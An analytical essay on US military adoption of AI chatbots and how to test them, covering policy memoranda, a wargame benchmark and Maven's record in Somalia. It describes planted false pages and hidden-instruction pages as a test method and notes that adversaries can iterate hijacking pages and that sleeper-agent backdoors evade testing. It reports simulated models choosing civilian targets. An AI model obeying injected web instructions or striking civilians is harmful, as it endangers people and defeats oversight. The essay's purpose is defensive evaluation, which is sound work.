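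In January 2026 Hegseth released a memorandum to speed up the Pentagon's adoption of AI, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that on 9 January Hegseth also ordered a new policy under which companies must accept "any lawful use" of their models. A use can be lawful even if the model does it badly. OpenAI has told reporters that ChatGPT isn't suitable for combat, but under such a contract the company couldn't stop the Pentagon from lawfully using it there.

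President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June. It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and requires a review every year after that. It isn't clear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. The memorandum doesn't tell the Pentagon to add decision-support systems to the directive.

Other parts of the memorandum matter more for systems that read the web, because they apply to all AI that national security agencies adopt. Agencies must test these systems for reliability and robustness, among other qualities. Robustness here means maintaining performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". A chatbot whose search results are full of enemy pages is arguably outside its intended conditions, so a serious test of robustness would have to include such pages.

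The memorandum gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard test methods for White House review. The methods will be published only "where appropriate", so outsiders may never see them. The memorandum also calls for an AI test range, if Congress funds one, and for training that covers AI's limitations.

At the same time, it tells agencies to give their staff the most advanced models "without delay". Each new model can fail in new ways, so agencies that adopt models faster must either test more often or rely on test results from older models.

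Rosen and Anderson-Samways report that Congress, in section 1533 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, provided for a Pentagon team on AI model assessment and oversight, which will develop a standard framework. They recommend more money for testing in the meantime. Judging by its name, the team will assess models, but it isn't clear whether it will also assess how people use them.

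The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft for fiscal year 2027, which it finished on 10 June, is much more detailed. Liang reports that covered systems would need human supervision, a way to intervene, and records of the data and logic behind target selection. The draft would also create a repository of failures and near misses, which would give testers real examples if planners reported every false page they caught. Under the House committee's version, the Pentagon would cover many of the same issues in its directive but decide more of the details itself. Over the summer, it was uncertain whether the Senate text would become law.

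Another provision, drafted in the U.S. Congress, would require the Pentagon to notify defence committees within 30 days of waiving Directive 3000.09 for a weapon. It would not lead to notifications about decision-support systems, because the directive places no requirements on them.

### What officials have tested

OpenAI announced the military version of ChatGPT on 9 February in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026). By mid-June the company expected a release in early July, according to Konkel and Kelley's *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says* (2026). The release came on 31 August, after what the news site Defense One calls "months of security testing". As far as officials have described it, the testing covered the protection of data and networks, not the accuracy of answers.

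OpenAI's announcement promised "reliable performance", but neither the company nor the Pentagon has published a measurement of it for the military version.

The office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which examines whether military equipment works in realistic conditions, is the natural body to test people and software together. The Senate draft would have it check that AI systems function "against adaptive adversaries". But Liang reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. The office would then struggle to do its existing work, and tests with human participants and a team of attackers cost more than running a list of questions through a model.

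| Test or plan | Data protection | Model behaviour | Person and system together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security tests of ChatGPT Mil | Yes | None reported | None reported |
| Standard methods under the June memorandum | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Section 1533 framework | Unclear | Yes, once it exists | Unclear |
| Operational test office, under the Senate draft | Partly | Yes | Probably, if it has the money |
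| Air Force DASH trials | No | Yes, apparently without the web | Yes, apparently without the web |

### Language models choosing targets

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested how three commercial models behave when they make military decisions themselves. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 acted for nations in a simulated crisis, choosing from a fixed list of actions over several turns. Drinkall ran 90 simulations set in three regions.

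The benchmark counts strikes on civilian targets and on dual-use targets, which serve both civilians and the military. It also gives each strike a simulated casualty value to measure how much civilian harm the model's decisions allow.

All three models chose civilian targets, violating the law-of-war rule that attackers must distinguish civilian objects from military ones. Violation rates ranged from 16.7% to 66.7%. Llama chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, and Gemini chose 0.90. The average casualty value rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones. A single-question test would not have shown this increase.

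The differences between models look real, even with only 90 simulations. If the breach rates are shares of simulations and each model played 30, the best model had breaches in 5 and the worst in 20. The true rates could then lie anywhere between about 6% and 35% for the best model and 47% and 83% for the worst, ranges that don't overlap.

What the results mean for a headquarters is less clear. Drinkall presents the study as a proof of concept and does not claim to predict how models adapted for the military would behave. The study used ordinary public models, two of them from 2024, and nobody reviewed their choices before they took effect. It compared the models only with one another, not with officers, so it can't show whether people in the same crisis would also have accepted more harm in later turns.

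The conclusion that choosing a model means choosing a level of legal and moral risk does carry over fairly well, since GenAI.mil gives its users three models to choose from. With a small change, the benchmark could also test web access. Testers could give the models a search tool, plant a page claiming that a hospital houses a command post, and see whether strikes on civilian targets increase.

### Somalia before and after Maven

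An Airwars study by Shabibi compares civilian harm in Somalia before and after the US military introduced Maven there. According to Shabibi, Maven's software for recognising objects in drone footage arrived at Baledogle Airbase in December 2017. The figures below come from Bot Mutiny's summary, except the last row, which is calculated from the others.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
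| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the rise in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. If each strike had killed as many civilians as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60, which accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 came from a higher average number of deaths per strike. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from roughly 9 in 64 to at least 31 in 153, but with so few strikes, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

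Maven may have increased the number of strikes, since its purpose was to find more targets faster, but the rules for strikes also changed. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". His administration loosened the standard for strikes there, which had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let lower-ranking commanders approve strikes and made more use of private contractors. Any of these changes could have raised both the number of strikes and the deaths per strike without any AI.

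To separate Maven's effect from that of the new rules, researchers could compare strikes with and without Maven in the same months and under the same rules. They would need to know which strikes used Maven, which the Pentagon rarely discloses. According to The Intercept, it is nearly impossible to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions. Even with the records, researchers would have to account for the possibility that commanders used Maven on the harder cases.

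The study is stronger as a reply to the claim that AI protects civilians. A Palantir spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". Deaths per strike did not fall in Somalia, so anyone making that claim has to argue that they would have risen even more without Maven. That is possible, but only the Pentagon has the evidence needed to show it.

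Shabibi also describes a case from Syria that shows why detection accuracy is a poor measure of safety. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor said that he and two friends were on their way home from work at an olive press. The friends died, and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim. If his account is right, a test that scored only detections would still have counted the case as a success, because Maven did detect a vehicle.

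Neither Maven in Somalia nor the models in Drinkall's simulations are known to have searched the web, so a system that does would need a new trial.

### A trial with officers and false pages

Suppose testers randomly assign 120 officers who plan supply runs to two groups of 60. Both groups use the same language model and internal files, but only one group's model can search the web. Each officer decides whether to send a convoy over a bridge in 20 cases.

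| Situation | Cases per officer | What the testers learn |
|---|---|---|
| Internal record and web both correct | 10 | Ordinary speed and accuracy |
| Internal record out of date, web correct | 3 | What web access adds |
| False page planted on the web | 3 | Whether officers act on it |
| Page with a hidden instruction | 2 | Whether the system obeys, and whether anyone notices |
| Web connection lost partway through | 2 | Whether officers notice and switch to another source |

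Testers would randomly assign officers a limit of three minutes for half of the cases and twenty minutes for the rest, for a total of about four hours per officer. Testers should score the order the officer gives, because a summary, whether true or false, affects the outcome only if the officer relies on it. Graders shouldn't know which group an order came from.

Testers would have to build a sealed copy of part of the web and plant the false pages there, because on the real web, civilians might read them and other chatbots might repeat them. The copy also needs a realistic search engine, because a planted page that always ranks first would make the system look worse than it is, and one that never appears would make it look safe.

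Each group of 60 officers makes 180 such decisions, because each officer sees three planted pages. If web access doubled the share of wrong orders from 10% to 20%, a trial of this size would have at best about a three-in-four chance of detecting the difference. Testers learn somewhat less from repeated decisions by the same officer than from decisions by different officers, so a larger trial would be safer.

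The comparison group lets testers weigh the benefit of web access against its harm. Suppose web access cuts wrong orders from 80% to 20% when the internal record is out of date, but raises them from 5% to 35% when someone has planted a false page. It then prevents 60 wrong orders for every 100 outdated records and causes 30 for every 100 planted pages. In this example, web access reduces wrong orders overall if planted pages are less than twice as common as outdated records.

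But some wrong orders do more harm than others. An outdated record might send a convoy on a detour, whereas an enemy plants a page to send it to a chosen place. If an error caused by a planted page is five times as harmful, web access is worthwhile only when planted pages are less than 0.4 times as common as outdated records. With 18% of bridge records out of date, as in the earlier example, that limit is about 7% of all questions.

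The same trial could measure what the system's searches reveal. Testers would save every query that left the system and give the list to an intelligence analyst who hadn't seen the cases. If the analyst could name the convoy's destination in most of the cases, the system would have a confidentiality problem even if every order was correct.

In a second round, the attackers should learn which pages failed, write better ones, and try them on officers who hadn't taken part before.

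### Three thousand trials without a failure

Even a large test with no failures leaves some doubt about a system's failure rate. If a system fails with probability p in each trial and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 1 in 1,000 and n at 3,000, this is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, and it is smaller for any higher p. Testers who see no failures in 3,000 trials can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives about the same limit. A single failure in 3,000 trials would raise the limit to about 1 in 630.

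A failure rate of 1 in 1,000 may not be good enough, because a headquarters that asks 500 questions a day could still have a failure every two days on average. To lower the bound to 1 in 100,000, testers would need 300,000 trials without a failure. A program that queries the model could feasibly run that many, but officers testing it in person could not.

Trials with people are also not fully independent. If 60 officers each complete 50 trials, one careless officer can account for many failures. A standard correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of trials per person and ρ is the correlation between one person's results. If m is 50 and ρ is 0.1, the divisor is 5.9, so the 3,000 trials are equivalent to about 500 independent ones, and the bound is roughly 1 in 170.

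The bound applies only to the mixture of pages in the test, and more trials can't make it cover an adapting enemy, who doesn't draw pages from that mixture. Suppose that 1 in 2,000 hostile pages would hijack the system. A test with 3,000 such pages would have a 22% chance of finding none that work, and the system would pass. An enemy who privately tries 10,000 versions on the commercial model has a better than 99% chance of finding at least one that works on that model. The enemy then publishes only that version, which may well work on the military system too, so the failure rate officers encounter has little to do with the rate in the test.

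Testing can also miss hidden behaviour built into a model. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn of "sleeper agents", models that someone has tampered with so that they behave normally until a particular trigger appears. Even 3,000 clean trials provide no evidence about the hidden behaviour if none of them contains the trigger.

The calculation is still useful for accidental errors, such as an old date or a misread weight limit, because those don't change in response to the test. For attacks, it makes more sense to report how many hours a skilled team needed to break the system and what the team then reached. Both kinds of result become outdated when the developer changes the model.

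### The case for fast release

Officials argue that delay also does harm. The June memorandum accuses earlier administrations of "undue bureaucracy" that kept the best technology from the people who needed it. When ChatGPT and Grok joined GenAI.mil, an official told Vincent that the department was moving at "wartime speed" to deploy capabilities "faster than our adversaries can adapt". Bondar and Mande make a similar argument about autonomous weapons, writing that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture" while Russia learns from every engagement.

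The case for giving military staff these tools is partly persuasive. Staff without an approved chatbot may put documents into a public one, and commanders without web access can make terrible mistakes by relying on old databases. People also learn a tool's weaknesses by using it, but an armed force learns from use only if someone records the errors. GenAI.mil reached more than two million weekly users without a published count of its errors.

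One critique of the June memorandum, Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026), describes it as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed. The privacy group EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to civil liberties, an objection about rights more than reliability. Senator Ruben Gallego told NOTUS that the country should deliberate "before we just run head on into it, because bad things could happen".

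A Defense Department official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions, and that responsibility rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". The official cited Directive 3000.09, but the directive sets a looser standard. It calls for appropriate human judgement and defines a class of weapons that need no further intervention once activated. Responsibility is also a weak safeguard if the operator can't check the system's output, because blaming an officer afterwards doesn't undo the harm. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that people under time pressure struggle to verify what these systems recommend.

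Speed and testing conflict less than either side suggests. Security work delayed ChatGPT's military release until 203 days after OpenAI announced it. A four-hour trial with 120 officers could have run during those months without postponing the release further, if the testers had a working version early enough.
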